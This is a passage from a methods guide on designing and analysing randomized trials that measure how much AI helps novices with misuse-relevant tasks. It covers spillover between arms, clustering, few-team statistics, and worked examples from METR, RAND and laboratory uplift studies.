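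These limits do not affect a study with 35 teams per arm, which can easily stratify on a few characteristics. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends stratifying on AI literacy and subject expertise, both measured before randomization. For labs, average baseline score, size and location are also reasonable choices. Researchers should choose a few characteristics that are likely to predict the outcome and adjust for them in the analysis. Hemming and Taljaard report that pair matching may be less useful than it appears, and with very few labs, constrained randomization is usually more flexible.

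### Why a team cannot simply switch between conditions

In a crossover design, each team works both with and without AI, in random order, and so serves as its own comparison. If teams' average results in the two periods have a correlation of 0.5, this design needs about 18 teams in total instead of the 70 in the running plan. But Hemming and Taljaard advise against crossover designs when effects can carry over from one period to the next. That can happen here because team members will still remember techniques they learned from the AI after researchers remove their access.

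Suppose a team scores 40 points without AI and 60 with it, practice adds 5 points in the second period, and teams that start with AI keep 8 points of its benefit after losing access. Teams that start with AI score 60 and then 53, a difference of 7 points in favour of AI. Teams that start without AI score 40 and then 65, a difference of 25. Averaging over the two orders gives 16 points instead of the true 20. The practice effect cancels out, but the carried-over benefit biases the estimate downward by 4 points, half its size.

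If every team starts without AI, no team has to unlearn it, but any improvement after teams get AI may also come from practice. A stepped-wedge design partly addresses this by giving teams AI at different, randomly chosen times. Researchers still have to separate the effect of AI from the general trend, usually by assuming that the effect appears immediately and stays constant, which is doubtful for a tool that people take weeks to learn.

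Researchers can also randomize each person's tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) did this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study for METR, which evaluates AI systems. They asked 16 developers to list real tasks, such as fixing bugs, on software projects they already worked on, and to forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether AI was allowed for each of the 246 tasks. Allowing AI increased completion time by 19 percent, although the developers believed afterwards that AI had cut it by 20 percent.

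Each developer worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between developers did not add noise to the comparison. Because the tasks were fixed before the coin toss, AI also could not inflate the results by leading people to split their work into more pieces. But the design assumes no interference between tasks, meaning that the time spent on one task does not depend on whether the developer could use AI for another. This assumption fails if code written with AI on Monday speeds up a task done without AI on Tuesday, which would hide part of AI's benefit. Such effects were possible because the developers chose their own order and sometimes worked on several tasks at once.

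Carry-over was probably modest in that trial, because the developers had on average five years of experience with their projects and a single AI-assisted task would teach them little about the next. But if novices in a biology study learn from AI in the first week how to keep cells alive, they can use that skill on every later task, with or without AI.

In a second METR experiment, which began in August 2025, developers withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had done this. Others did not want to take part at all, and one participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR (2026) collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial. Tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the returning developers (95 percent interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent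 more) and 4 percent less for the new ones (15 percent less to 9 percent more). METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, since the missing tasks were those on which people expected AI to help most. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this selection worse.

The newer tools also made the no-interference assumption less plausible. Some developers worked on a second, unrelated task while an AI agent completed the first, which made it hard to tell how long either took. METR notes that giving each developer AI for all tasks or for none would reduce the selection of tasks, but would also lower statistical power and lead more developers to refuse to take part. A team study could likewise lose teams that learn they will have to work for weeks without AI.

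Misuse studies can avoid the selection of tasks by setting the tasks themselves, which METR also proposes for its future work. Learning is still their main obstacle to task-level randomization, so they should normally keep each team in one condition throughout and use several tasks only to measure the team's performance more precisely. A group with AI might also choose a different route to its goal, and a trial that prescribes the protocol would miss any uplift from that choice. *Task Substitution and Uplift*, a May 2026 METR note, distinguishes uplift on old tasks, on new tasks and in the value of the work, and shows that these can differ substantially when people change what they work on.

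## Keeping the arms apart when participants share a lab or cohort

People in different arms can still meet in the lab, in class or on the way home, even when researchers randomize the right unit. The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested several ways to limit contamination between arms. Researchers can recruit from dispersed places, schedule the arms at different times, provide restricted laptops and block websites on the network. They can also monitor AI use in the control arm, remove people who break the rules, and hold an "amnesty" after the study in which participants can admit violations without penalty. Several practitioners also wanted incentives to comply, so that researchers need not rely on monitoring alone.

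Most of these measures target contamination, in which control participants use AI themselves. Separating the arms is the only one that directly limits spillover, though researchers can adapt the incentives and the amnesty to limit it too. Nearly every measure makes the study less realistic, and how much this matters depends on the threat model.

### Before randomization

If a study recruits 150 students from ten universities, most will know few of the others, whereas many students from a single department would share classes, housing and group chats. A laboratory study, however, can recruit only people willing to commute to it. People from different places also vary more in training, which adds noise unless the researchers adjust for it. Recruiting strangers loses little realism if the threat model is a lone novice, but more if it is a group of people who already know one another, because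 the sample contains no such groups.

The practitioners' list omits the easy step of asking applicants whom they know. Researchers can use the enrolment form to ask for the names of friends, housemates and labmates who have also applied, and of whoever told the applicant about the study. They can then randomize linked people as one unit, which puts them in the same arm.

Suppose 153 participants include 30 pairs of friends. If the researchers randomize everyone separately, they will split about half the pairs, and about 15 of the 76 control participants will have a friend in the AI arm. If each of those 15 gets half the benefit of AI through that friend, the leak *s* is about 0.10. The study would then need about 23 percent more people to keep its power, and would still underestimate the uplift by a tenth. Randomizing each pair together prevents this leak, and requires only about 8 percent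 more people if friends' results have a correlation of 0.2.

Randomizing acquaintances as one unit works less well when they form long chains. If Ana knows Ben from a course and Ben shares a flat with Carla, all three belong to the same unit, and more links like these can join half the sample together. Researchers can avoid this by counting only close ties, such as partners, housemates and people in the same lab. Friends in the same arm can still help each other, so a study of novices working alone should also put them in different sessions.

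### During the study

Separate rooms prevent control participants from overhearing AI users, watching their technique or competing with them for equipment. Using one room at different times is cheaper, but notes on a whiteboard or labelled tubes in a shared freezer can carry information from one arm to the other. If the AI arm always works in the morning, the time of day may affect the comparison, so the arms should regularly swap time slots, or each should have morning and afternoon groups.

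In ordinary laboratories, people with and without AI work side by side. Putting the two arms in separate rooms removes that contact, which is a real drawback for a study of how AI changes a workplace. It is a smaller drawback for most misuse studies, because they compare a world where people have AI with one where nobody does, and a control participant who never meets an AI user is closer to the world without AI.

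Blocking email and messaging reduces realism more, because a novice without AI might ask a friend with a biology degree or post a question on a forum. If AI mainly replaces that kind of help, a study that blocks the help in both arms will find a larger uplift than the novice would get in real life. Researchers could instead allow outside contact and record it, but then participants in the two arms could contact each other.

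Researchers can also keep laptops, notes and protocols on site and forbid study at home. This prevents participants from passing files to each other in the evening, but they can still talk. It also limits everyone to the scheduled hours, whereas a real attacker could use a model at any time. The AI arm may lose more from this limit than the control arm, which would make uplift look too small.

Pay affects how willing people are to share. A prize for the best result discourages participants from helping rivals but gives them a reason to hoard equipment. A bonus for the whole room encourages sharing. For a study of people working alone, an individual bonus for meeting a fixed standard is probably better, combined with a rule that participants must do their own work. Paskov and colleagues point out that strong incentives imitate real-world motivation but may tempt control participants to cheat.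 The same incentives could lead a control participant to ask a friend in the AI arm for help, and the friend would lose nothing by giving it.

### After the study

The practitioners proposed the amnesty to find control participants who had used AI, so that researchers could exclude their data. Interviews about spillover should cover both arms and ask participants what help they gave as well as what they received. Interviewers can ask who was involved, what they shared, when it happened and whether the recipient did anything differently afterwards. Researchers can then compare the two accounts of the same exchange. Researchers should pay any bonus before the interview, because participants who could still lose money have a reason to stay silent.

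These interviews do not make the experiment less realistic, because they take place after the work is over. However, they rely on participants' memory, which is less reliable after several weeks, and participants cannot report AI help that they did not recognise as such.

Excluding everyone who admits to receiving help can create a new bias. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 42 of the 76 control participants succeeded at growing cells in culture. Suppose, for illustration, that 16 of the 76 had received AI help from other participants and that 12 of those 16 had succeeded. Excluding them would lower the control arm's success rate from 55 to 50 percent and raise the estimated uplift from about 14 to 19 points. This would correct the estimate if the help had caused those successes, but people who seek help may be more persistent and might have succeeded without it. The main analysis should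 therefore keep everyone, and a second analysis can exclude those who received help to show how much the result depends on them.

### How Hong and colleagues separated the arms

Hong and colleagues' trial of novices is the most fully documented example of these measures in a biology laboratory. They recruited participants in greater Boston through local universities, social media, recruitment platforms and community events. Participants could have at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory techniques. About 81 percent were undergraduates, so some may well have known each other, but Hong and colleagues do not report asking whether they did.

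Before randomization, all 153 participants had four hours of training in how to use language models and chose either a morning session (8 to 12) or an afternoon session (1 to 5). An independent statistician then randomized people to the AI arm or the control arm within each session. The arms worked in separate spaces, and randomizing within sessions was meant to guarantee enough workstations in each space. It also spread any difference between people who prefer mornings and people who prefer afternoons evenly across the arms.

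The trial ran for 39 sessions of four hours, five days a week. Participants had to work independently, without guidance from staff, and figure out which protocols and materials to use. The researchers provided laptops and phones, which participants used only during sessions. Hong and colleagues blocked chat and email, let control participants read forums but not post on them, and forbade everyone to study the tasks at home. Software recorded which programs and websites participants used. Participants received an hourly wage, and a bonus if they completed the protocol. Two coordinators who knew the assignments collected the samples, and staff mixed samples from both arms before blinded assessors judged them.

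The arms were about equal on the primary outcome, completing all three core tasks (5.2 percent with AI and 6.6 percent without). The AI arm did better at cell culture (68.8 against 55.3 percent) and succeeded at it about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 participants who met the attendance rule, the cell-culture rates were 79.7 percent with AI and 62.5 percent without (*p* = 0.025), but this comparison is less reliable because AI access may have influenced who kept attending. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, reports smaller differences on the other two core tasks, with success rates of 18 percent with AI and 12 percent without for virus production, and 16 and 18 percent for assembling DNA.

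Hong and colleagues report no rule about conversations between participants outside the sessions, and no measure of what people shared. Their exit survey asked control participants only about their own AI use, and seven of the 76 did not answer. Some AI help may therefore have reached the control arm, but it is unlikely to explain the primary result. The upper limit of the 95 percent interval for that result is an uplift of 6.9 points. If control participants had obtained a fifth of AI's benefit through others (*s* = 0.2), dividing by 1 − *s* would raise this limit to about 8.6 points. They would have to have obtained about 68 percent of the benefit for the limit to reach the 21.6 points that Hong and colleagues had planned to detect, which is hard to believe when the arms worked in separate spaces.

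The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of focused work, according to a post for METR by one of its senior authors. The author also predicts that studies of expert teams will be substantially harder, partly because such teams are harder to recruit. Keeping the arms apart will probably be harder too, since specialists in a narrow field often know each other.

### The price of separate rooms

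Separate rooms block spillover between the arms, but participants in a room share equipment and can influence one another. If one control participant finds an excellent video on cell culture and shows it to the room, the whole group may improve, and AI will look less useful than it is. A faulty incubator in the control room would make AI look more useful than it is. Randomizing individuals doesn't solve this problem, because the shared experience begins after randomization.

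In Hong and colleagues' trial, two arms and two sessions make four groups of about 38 people. The calculation below is an illustration and not a finding of the trial, since Hong and colleagues give no intraclass correlation (ρ) for these groups. It assumes that people stayed in the same group throughout, and applies the usual design effect to the cell-culture result:

| Assumed ρ | Effective sample size | Standard deviation between groups | Standard error of the difference between arms |
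|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 153 | 0 points | 8 points |
| 0.01 | 112 | 5 points | 9 points |
| 0.05 | 54 | 11 points | 13 points |

The observed difference of about 14 points is 1.7 standard errors in the first row but only 1.0 in the last. The trial was designed for 90 percent power, but that would fall to about 80 percent at ρ = 0.01 and to just over 50 percent at ρ = 0.05.

Nobody knows which value of the correlation is right. *Clustering of continuous and binary outcomes at the general practice level* found a median of 0.01 among 17 trials that randomized individual patients, with half the values between 0.00 and 0.03. However, patients of one medical practice rarely meet, while these participants spent up to 156 hours in the same space. The range of 0.05 to 0.2 suggested earlier for existing labs is probably too high here, because random assignment made the groups alike at the start. Requiring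 participants to work independently should have lowered the correlation further.

With four groups, two per arm, an effect of AI would be very hard to tell from a difference between rooms. The standard error of the difference between arms cannot fall below the standard deviation between groups, however many people are in each group. Researchers would also have to estimate that standard deviation from two differences, one within each arm. A *t*-test that does so has only two degrees of freedom, so the difference between arms must exceed 4.3 standard errors to be significant at the two-sided 5 percent level, compared with about 2 in a study with many groups.

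An ordinary test that ignores the rooms can still show whether assignment to one arm, including its room and the other people in it, led to different results from assignment to the other arm, but not how much of the difference came from AI.

### Trials that randomize individuals but treat them in groups

Medical researchers face the same problem when they randomly assign patients to group therapy. *Individually Randomized Group-Treatment Trials*, a guide from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), defines this design as one in which researchers randomize individuals but deliver at least part of the treatment in groups, or through someone several participants share, such as a therapist. NIH's *Choosing The Right Design* treats it as one of four main types of trial, alongside ordinary individual randomization, cluster randomization and the stepped wedge.

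An uplift study with separate rooms resembles these trials even if each person has a private AI account. The degree of resemblance depends on how much people in a room interact.

*Accounting for Context in Randomized Trials after Assignment* explains why each arm that works in groups needs several of them. If everyone in the AI arm works in one group, researchers cannot measure how much results vary from group to group, so they have no valid standard error for the difference between arms. With several groups, they can estimate this variation with a multilevel model, which for a test score is

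*Y*ᵢⱼ = *a* + *bT*ⱼ + *u*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ.

Here *Y*ᵢⱼ is the score of person *i* in group *j*, and *T*ⱼ is 1 for groups with AI and 0 for the others. The term *u*ⱼ is the part of the score shared by everyone in a group, *e*ᵢⱼ is the part specific to the person, and *b* is the estimated uplift. If AI users share rooms while control participants work alone at home, only the AI arm has a *u*ⱼ term. If both arms share rooms, researchers can let the variance of *u*ⱼ differ between arms, provided there are enough groups to estimate both variances.

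The sample size calculation also has to allow for these groups, which researchers often overlook. *Randomised controlled trials of group interventions with an individual level comparator* (Bradshaw and Montgomery, 2015) reviewed 738 trial protocols, 37 of which compared a group treatment with individual care. Researchers recognised that the arms might differ in clustering in only eight of the 37, and increased their sample for it in only three. The title of NIH Collaboratory's *New Podcast Calls Attention to Underrecognized IRGT Trial Design* (2026) suggests that the neglect continues. The podcast discusses a paper by Jonathan Moyer and David Murray on how to analyse such trials when the grouping is complicated. An uplift study would have this difficulty if participants moved between morning and afternoon sessions and so belonged to more than one group.

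### More rooms, with fewer people in each

Separating the arms loses less precision when the same people are divided into more groups. The table keeps the total at 153 participants, with half the groups in each arm. The last column uses the break-even rule from the previous section to give the leak at which separate rooms become as precise as rooms that mix the arms. In mixed rooms, differences between rooms cancel out, but AI help can spread.

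| Groups in total | People per group | Effective sample size, ρ = 0.01 | Effective sample size, ρ = 0.05 | Standard errors needed for significance | Break-even *s*, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 38 | 112 | 54 | 4.3 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 19 | 130 | 80 | 2.4 | 0.29 |
| 16 | 9 or 10 | 141 | 107 | 2.1 | 0.18 |

With four groups and ρ = 0.05, a study in mixed rooms could lose two fifths of the uplift to spillover and still be as precise as one with separate rooms. But its estimate would be far too low, which is the more dangerous error in a misuse study. Using sixteen small groups keeps the arms apart and recovers most of the lost precision. The gain may be smaller than in the table if people in small groups get to know each other better, which would raise ρ.

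Four laboratory rooms can accommodate sixteen groups if each room hosts a morning and an afternoon group in each of two waves of participants. Every session and every wave should include both arms, so that a new model released between waves does not affect only one arm. People in the first wave should also agree not to discuss the tasks with later recruits.

If researchers have only two rooms, they can at least swap them between the arms halfway through. Better equipment in one room would then benefit both arms about equally, although participants would still work alongside the same people. Swapping is awkward when people have living cells in an incubator, so the best time is between tasks. The researchers would also have to clear away notes and labelled materials first, or the control arm would get AI help from what the other arm left behind.

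## Analysing and reporting a study with few teams

Teams are expensive to recruit and supervise, so many uplift studies will have fewer of them than the earlier calculations require. With only a dozen teams, common statistical methods can show uplift that isn't there or miss real uplift. RAND's study of attack planning illustrates most of the difficulties. The researchers published every team's score, so anyone can redo the analysis.

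### RAND's twelve teams

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) tested whether language models helped small groups plan a biological attack. The study is now outdated as evidence about AI because its two models date from the summer of 2023.

Twelve "cells" of three researchers played attackers. The suggested mix was a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone with language model experience. Three cells worked on each of four fictional scenarios: one had only the internet, one also had a model the report calls A, and one also had a model it calls B. Each cell had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan, and none did any laboratory work.

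Eight experts judged each plan on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), four of them for biological and four for operational feasibility. They scored the plans separately, discussed them at a two-day meeting and then gave final scores. Mouton and colleagues combined the two kinds of feasibility into a viability score by multiplying them and taking the square root, so that a plan had to do well on both to score highly:

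| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight cells with AI averaged 3.30, which was 0.22 points lower than the four without it (p = 0.64). No plan reached 7, where the "satisfactory" range begins. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models could not usefully help plan such an attack, but added that their results could not rule out risk. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned against treating the finding as conclusive. With many more participants, the same difference in scores could have been statistically significant.

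The researchers ran three extra cells, all in the third scenario and all with AI. Two consisted of people with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third consisted of people who were highly experienced with language models but had no background in biology or operations, and scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 cells. Mouton and colleagues inferred that the make-up of a cell accounted for more of the variation than access to AI did.

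That may well be right, but three cells are weak evidence for it. The researchers chose them to be unusual, so the differences among them overstate how much ordinary teams differ. The top-scoring cell also started late, and only four experts judged its plan, without the formal discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Since all three cells had AI, comparing them also cannot show whether AI helps novices more than experienced people. Mouton and colleagues' advice to recruit more teams and standardise their skills is sound either way.

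### What four teams against eight can show

Within each arm, the RAND scores had a standard deviation of about 0.89 points. Call this between-team standard deviation *s*. With four teams in one arm and eight in the other, the standard error of the difference is

*s* × √(1/4 + 1/8) = 0.61*s*.

A study of this size has 80 percent power in a two-sided test at the 5 percent level only if the true effect is at least about 3.1 standard errors, or 1.9*s*. In RAND's case that is 1.7 points, which would raise the average plan from 3.5 to 5.2. On the experts' scale, a plan scored 3 has significant flaws and a plan scored 5 has several modest ones. Splitting the twelve teams evenly would have lowered the minimum detectable effect only slightly, to about 1.8*s*.

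Even the figure of 1.7 points is rough, because twelve teams give a poor estimate of *s*. The 95 percent interval for *s* runs from about 0.6 to 1.6, so the minimum detectable effect could be between 1.2 and 3 points.

Mouton and colleagues give a lower figure of about 1.0 for the change their sample could have detected. That is close to the smallest observed difference that would have been significant in their test. A true effect of that size would reach significance only about half the time, because the observed difference would fall below the threshold as often as above it. They also estimate that detecting a difference of 0.22 points would take ten times as many teams. But with 120 teams split in the same proportions, the power would be only about one third. Reaching 80 percent would take nearly 400 teams and, at up to 240 hours each, about 95,000 hours of work. A true gain of one point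 is a more realistic target and would require about 14 teams per arm.

The minimum detectable effect describes a design before any data are collected. Afterwards, the confidence interval is more informative. For the two models together, it runs from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 0.8, which is evidence against an average gain of a full point. For model A alone, it runs from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 2.0, so the study could not exclude a two-point gain from that model. This matters because a release decision usually concerns a single model.

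The number of possible assignments also limits how small the *p*-value can be. If the researchers randomly chose, within each scenario, which of the three cells would have only the internet, there were 3⁴ = 81 possible assignments. In a randomization test, 53 of them give a difference at least as large as the observed one in either direction, so *p* is 0.65, almost the same as the published value. Even the most extreme result could not give a one-sided *p*-value below 1/81, or 0.012.

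The design therefore could not have met the threshold of 0.005 that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets for novel causal claims. A fifth scenario with three more cells would have allowed 243 assignments, making the smallest possible *p*-value 0.004. A *t*-test has no such minimum, but a *p*-value below 0.005 from twelve teams depends on the scores being normally distributed even in the tails, which twelve teams are too few to check. At the 0.005 threshold, the minimum detectable effect by *t*-test rises to about 2.8*s*, or 2.5 points.

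The guidelines justify the strict threshold on the grounds that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. This makes sense for a claim that AI helps, but in a misuse study, missing a real uplift is the more dangerous error, and a stricter threshold makes it more likely.

For claims of little or no effect, the guidelines suggest an equivalence test. Researchers decide in advance how large an uplift would matter, then check whether the data exclude it. At the usual one-sided 5 percent level, the upper limit in the RAND data is a gain of about 0.6 points, so the data would have passed with a margin of one point but failed with a margin of half a point. At the 0.5 percent level, the upper limit is about 1.2 points, and the data would have failed with either margin. This calculation only illustrates the method, because a test whose margin is chosen after the data are known is weak evidence.

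### Why 96 ratings are not 96 observations

Eight experts judging twelve plans produce 96 ratings. An analysis that treated these ratings as independent would overstate the sample size, because all eight ratings of a plan concern the work of the same three people. If that team happened to include an unusually good strategist, all eight ratings would be higher, and the analysis would count one piece of luck eight times.

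Suppose the true quality of plans varies between teams with a standard deviation of 0.8, and each expert's rating adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. A team's average over eight ratings has a standard deviation of √(0.8² + 1²/8) = 0.87, so the correct standard error for comparing four teams with eight is 0.54. Treating all the ratings as independent gives about 0.28, roughly half the correct figure. A test at the 5 percent level would then give a false positive about 30 percent of the time when there is no effect.

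Even an unlimited number of experts would reduce the standard error only from 0.54 to 0.49, because the teams would still differ. Experts also share some opinions, and RAND's experts discussed the plans before giving their final scores, so their errors were probably not independent.

Mouton and colleagues avoided this mistake. A *t*-test on the twelve team scores, allowing for different variances in the two arms, reproduces their published result. If they had counted ratings instead of teams, the standard error would have halved. The upper limit for the effect of AI would then have fallen from 0.8 points to about 0.2, and the study would have seemed to rule out almost any gain. The mistake produces false reassurance when a study finds no difference, although people usually describe it as a source of false discoveries.

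Analysts can make the same error with chat messages, repeated tasks or laboratory samples. In each case, they should ask what the researchers assigned to the arms. If it was teams, readers can use only the number of teams to judge how well chance differences between the arms are likely to have cancelled out.

### Methods for few teams, and how each goes wrong

Statisticians compare methods by simulating thousands of trials in which the treatment has no effect, then counting how often each method gives a statistically significant result. At the usual significance level, this should happen 5 percent of the time. A method with a higher rate gives too many false positives, while one with a much lower rate is too conservative and will miss real effects.

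The simplest method is to summarise each team's results as one number and compare the arms with a *t*-test. Its degrees of freedom are the number of teams minus two, so the test accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the variation between teams from only a few of them. Kahan, Forbes and colleagues (2016), in *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials*, found that this method kept the false-positive rate below 5.2 percent with as few as six clusters. The test gives each team equal weight, so it estimates the team-average effect, which suits most misuse studies.

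Pass-or-fail outcomes need more care. Thompson, Leyrat and colleagues (2022), in *Cluster randomised trials with a binary outcome*, simulated trials with 8 to 30 clusters. Analysing unweighted cluster averages produced too many false positives in only 1 percent of their scenarios. But when clusters averaged ten people and about a tenth of them succeeded, the method underestimated real effects. They were estimating odds ratios, which are undefined for a cluster with no successes, so they added half a success and half a failure to every cluster. In small clusters, this adjustment shrinks the estimated difference between the arms. Uplift studies with small teams and hard tasks will have many teams with no successes. Comparing each team's plain success rate avoids the adjustment.

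In a small study, weighting teams by the information they contain can be unreliable even when their sizes vary, because the weights depend on the intraclass correlation, which is hard to estimate from few teams. In simulations with small clusters and rare successes, weighted averages gave too many false positives in two thirds of the scenarios.

Mixed models, such as the multilevel model for separate rooms, can adjust for individual characteristics and use information from unequal teams more efficiently. But without a correction, they rely on having enough teams to estimate the between-team variance well. Kahan and colleagues found false-alarm rates of 8.4 to 8.6 percent with six clusters. Corrections such as Satterthwaite's compare the result with a *t* distribution whose degrees of freedom reflect the small number of clusters. These corrections brought the rate back to about 5 percent for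 continuous scores. In *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, Nugent and Kleinman (2021) warn that both common tests for these models can give wrong error rates in small trials, and compare different choices of degrees of freedom.

For pass-or-fail outcomes, a corrected mixed model can instead be too conservative. With eight clusters averaging ten people, the best version that Thompson and colleagues tested produced false positives only 0.8 percent of the time, because it overestimated the standard error.

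Cluster-robust standard errors require fewer assumptions about why teammates have similar results. The analyst fits an ordinary model, adds up the prediction errors within each team and measures uncertainty from the variation between these totals. With few teams, the model fits the data too closely, so the totals are too small and the result looks too certain. Generalised estimating equations (GEE), which medical researchers often use with these standard errors, gave false positives in 18.5 percent of the six-cluster simulations. Corrected versions controlled the rate, but the one Thompson and colleagues preferred had about 10 percent lower power than an analysis of cluster averages when the intraclass correlation was 0.1.

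| Method | Simulated trial | False alarms (target 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| GEE, uncorrected | 6 clusters, continuous score | 18.5% |
| Mixed model, uncorrected | 6 clusters, continuous score | 8.4–8.6% |
| Cluster averages, or either model with a correction | 6 or more clusters, continuous score | Below 5.2% |
| Mixed model, corrected | 8 clusters of about 10, pass or fail | 0.8% |
| Mixed model, corrected | 12 clusters of about 10, pass or fail | 1.9% |
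| Mixed model, corrected | 30 clusters of about 10, pass or fail | 3.8% |

The first three rows come from Kahan and colleagues and the others from Thompson and colleagues.

An uneven split between the arms also causes problems. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference*, a 2023 paper, simulates trials with 12 or 24 clusters and varies how many receive the treatment. According to the paper, existing methods generally perform very poorly when either arm has few clusters, even if the other has plenty. Researchers with three AI teams and thirty control teams should therefore be more concerned about having only three AI teams than reassured by the total of 33.

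The wild cluster bootstrap is a popular remedy. The analyst fits a model in which AI has no effect and records each participant's residual, the gap between the actual and predicted result. The analyst then generates artificial datasets by randomly selecting teams and reversing the signs of all their members' residuals. The *p*-value is the share of these datasets in which the apparent effect is at least as strong as the one in the real data.

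With *G* teams, there are only 2ᴳ patterns of signs, or 64 for six teams. According to the guide *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), the bootstrap can work remarkably well even with very few clusters. But when only a few clusters are treated, it usually finds too few effects, and with a single treated cluster it may find almost none. *Randomization Inference* (2024) adds that with few clusters the method seems to need rather restrictive conditions, with explanatory variables distributed similarly in every cluster. These conditions are hard to satisfy when some teams have AI throughout and others never do.

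Randomization tests use only the assignments that the researchers could have made, so they are valid with any number of teams and do not require normally distributed outcomes, provided the analyst reproduces the actual assignment procedure, including any blocks and restrictions. They have two weaknesses. With few teams, they can produce only a limited set of *p*-values, and they test the strict hypothesis that AI changed no team's result. Turning the test into a confidence interval requires a further assumption, usually that AI changes every team's score by the same amount.

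Bayesian models combine the data with a prior, a statement of which effects were plausible beforehand. With hundreds of teams the prior hardly matters, but with twelve it can change the conclusion. Suppose an analyst asks how likely it is that AI raised RAND's viability scores by more than half a point, taking the estimate of −0.22 and its standard error of 0.46 as given:

| Prior belief about the effect of AI | Probability of a gain above 0.5 points |
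|---|---|
| Centred on 0, standard deviation 0.5 | 3% |
| Centred on 0, standard deviation 2 | 5–6% |
| Centred on a gain of 0.5, standard deviation 0.5 | 12% |

Someone who expected uplift would still consider a meaningful gain four times as likely as a sceptic would. A full model also needs a prior for the spread between teams, which affects the width of the final interval. Researchers who choose this method should fix their priors before seeing the data and show the result under at least one sceptical prior and one that treats uplift as likely. The method gives the probability that uplift exceeds a stated size, which is closer to what a safety decision requires than a *p*-value is.

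For a study with fewer than about 20 teams of similar size, the best default is an unweighted comparison of team averages, with a randomization test as a check. When team sizes vary widely, Thompson and colleagues found that the corrected mixed model had about 10 percent higher power. Researchers should choose one main analysis before they see any results, because even sound methods can give different results. Kahan and colleagues reanalysed TRIGGER, a trial of blood transfusion policies with six clusters and 936 patients. Three acceptable methods all estimated that the restrictive policy saved 0.7 units of blood per patient, but their *p*-values were 0.04, 0.12 and 0.15. *Update on the transfusion in gastrointestinal bleeding (TRIGGER) trial*, the trial's statistical plan, had specified in advance an analysis of cluster averages with equal weights because there were so few clusters.

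Medical researchers have often neglected these corrections. Kahan and colleagues reviewed 100 cluster trials published in 2011, which had a median of 25 clusters. Of the 99 that stated how many clusters they had, 64 had too high a risk of a false positive. None of the trials that used mixed models or GEE reported a small-sample correction.

### Should small studies test hypotheses at all?

If a study with a dozen teams can detect only enormous effects, researchers might do better to observe closely how people use AI. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, based on a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a common procedure that takes about three days. Five could use the internet, and the other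 five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. Participants worked separately, and an expert helped anyone who was stuck.

Three of the five people with AI completed all the steps at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. A chemical test then confirmed the protein for three people with AI and two without. All three results favour AI, but they are not independent because they describe the same ten people. If AI made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one at the first attempt would arise about half the time. With five people per arm, Fisher's exact test reaches the two-sided 5 percent level only if the success rates differ by at least 80 percentage points, and it cannot reach the 0.5 percent level whatever the result.

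Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for uplift studies, because people vary too much and the outcome is too hard to measure. They recommend dividing the task into segments, recording the number and type of mistakes in each, and treating observations of how people use the AI as a main outcome. While developing the study, they found that a version of ChatGPT with video and speech often gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. Success rates would not have revealed this problem, which matters to anyone building a laboratory assistant or deciding where safeguards might work.

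Walsh notes that all the plans in the RAND study fell short, but perhaps for different reasons, and suggests that comparing those reasons systematically could help identify ways to reduce the risk. Mouton and colleagues learned a good deal from chat logs and interviews, including that most cells with model A found it too unhelpful and relied on ordinary web searches instead.

Observation can show that something is possible without a *p*-value, for example when one team of novices finishes a difficult procedure by following an AI's advice and the logs record how. But it cannot show how often this would happen or whether the team would have succeeded without the AI. Observers who know which teams have AI may also notice what they expect to see. Clustering remains a problem too, because a mistake that one member makes and two others copy appears three times in the notes but has only one origin.

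The argument also holds only if nobody yet needs a single unambiguous answer from these studies, which is hard to reconcile with company policies that tie safeguards to evaluation results. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of good reporting in which meeting any three of five conditions would raise a model's risk level. One of the conditions is an uplift of at least 30 percentage points among novices, and nobody can apply a rule like this to a set of field notes.

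Romero-Severson and colleagues base a rule of thumb for sample size on how persistent an attacker is. If an attacker has a 1 percent chance of giving up after a failure, they suggest at least 100 people in the AI arm, so that the study can detect successes that occur about 1 percent of the time. But if the true success rate is 1 percent, a study with 100 people has only a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one success. Raising that chance to 95 percent requires about 300 people. If the threat is a group, these sample sizes refer to teams rather than people.

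Researchers with few teams can still randomize, record every step, publish the estimated uplift with its full interval, and use their observations to decide what a larger study should measure. They should claim less than they would from a larger study, and the results should not serve as the main evidence that a model is safe.

### What to report

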